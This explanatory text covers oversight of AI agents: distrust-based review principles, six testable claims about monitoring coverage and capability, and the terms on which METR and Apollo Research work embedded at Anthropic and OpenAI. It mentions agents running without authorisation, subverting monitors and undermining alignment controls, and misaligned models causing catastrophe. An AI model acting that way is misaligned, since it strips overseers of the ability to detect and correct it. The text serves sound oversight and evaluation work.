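So far the shop has mostly guarded against bad agents and bad monitors, but its reviewers and managers can fail too, because they lack competence or benefit from ignoring problems. In 2023 the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed designing human oversight to account for such failures. He drew on the idea in democratic theory that people can reasonably trust a government because its institutions are built on distrust, with elections and courts to catch those who abuse their power.

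Laux derived six principles. He wrote them mainly for public institutions, but each has a rough counterpart at the shop:

- **Justification:** reviewers write down why they cleared or stopped something.
- **Periodical mandates:** nobody reviews the same team's agents indefinitely.
- **Collective decisions:** it takes two people to restart a withdrawn agent.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** the team that builds the monitor doesn't also grade it.
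- **Justiciability and accountability:** an engineer or customer can challenge a decision before someone who didn't make it.
- **Transparency:** the monitor's error rates, including the embarrassing ones, are open to everyone who relies on it.

Laux doesn't claim that this removes the risk, and some of the measures have drawbacks. Rotating reviewers means losing people who know a team's code well, and a second signature can become a formality if the second person assumes that the first one checked. Separating building from grading seems the most valuable of the six for a company like the shop, because it takes little effort and the builders have the most obvious reason to prefer easy tests.

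### Checks from outside the company

AI developers have relied on their own employees for internal oversight, even though a developer's mistakes could affect many people. In late 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model isn't enough because much of the risk depends on things an outsider can't see, such as whether the monitors cover every place the company uses its agents and how staff respond to alarms.

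#### Claims that an outsider can test

An evaluator with a desk and a password still needs to know what to look for. In November 2026 monika_j and Hobbhahn set out six claims that a developer should be able to support about its monitoring, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. They begin with:

- **Coverage:** monitors run wherever the company uses its agents internally.
- **Capability:** if an agent started running inside the company without authorisation, the monitors would detect it.
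- **Trust:** the monitors themselves are trusted.

Together, the six claims are meant to establish whether the developer would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident properly. They deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and blocking, so a company could support all six claims and still be unable to stop an agent it had caught.

Breaking the question up like this is useful because one claim can fail while another holds. The shop's monitor might catch 80% of misconduct in the transcripts it reads, while a tenth of the agents send it no transcripts. An evaluator who measured only capability would report 80%, but the true figure across all agents would be closer to 72%. OpenAI similarly finds outside reports in general most useful when they specify which claim the test set-up addresses.

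#### The terms on which evaluators work

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

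OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including METR. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's part. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers should at least be able to tell how much it was allowed to see.

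Two METR assessments of Anthropic show how such terms work in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed the older, stricter terms. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither, and no conclusion changed.

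Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

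Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the company's measures as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by pervasive, undetected misalignment. It also includes Claude's assessment of the report's argument, which may help find mistakes but can't replace an outside review, since Claude is the system in question.

The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions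 and list what kinds of evidence were missing.

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed appeared intact, while the one based on closer access appeared with most of its best evidence removed. An evaluator who reads one document has few secrets to reveal, and better access produces more findings that the company wants to protect. As a result, the public has to take more on trust from the evaluators who know the most.

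These evaluators can disagree with the company. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns.

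### Cost, delay, independence and confidentiality

No arrangement does well on all four of these. Evaluators who stay longer can design better tests and rerun the ones that fail, but they take up the developer's staff time and may hold up a release. Continuous assessment costs more but reduces the delay, since evaluators don't start from nothing each time.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate, never lets payment depend on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Evaluators that take no payment from developers have less reason to please them, but they need other funding, which may limit how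 many there can be.

Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the company it is evaluating for practical support. Hall and Thompson recount that during the Hugging Face investigation, METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its AI analysts could process. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the final visit. OpenAI agreed each time, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation without refusing anything outright.

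Confidentiality is the hardest to give up, because there are good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of how a monitor works could help someone evade it, and customers haven't agreed to let strangers read their data. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines reduces the risk of a leak, but the public still can't check their evidence. A published list of what the company removed, like METR's, is a reasonable compromise as long as readers trust METR.

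The shop can't afford eleven weeks of outside experts. If it can pay for one week a quarter, an expert could read 480 transcripts in those 40 hours, far too few to learn much about rare misconduct. The expert would do better to check the assumptions behind the shop's own audit: whether every agent appears in the logs, whether the staff chose their samples at random, and whether the on-call engineer can stop an agent when asked without warning.
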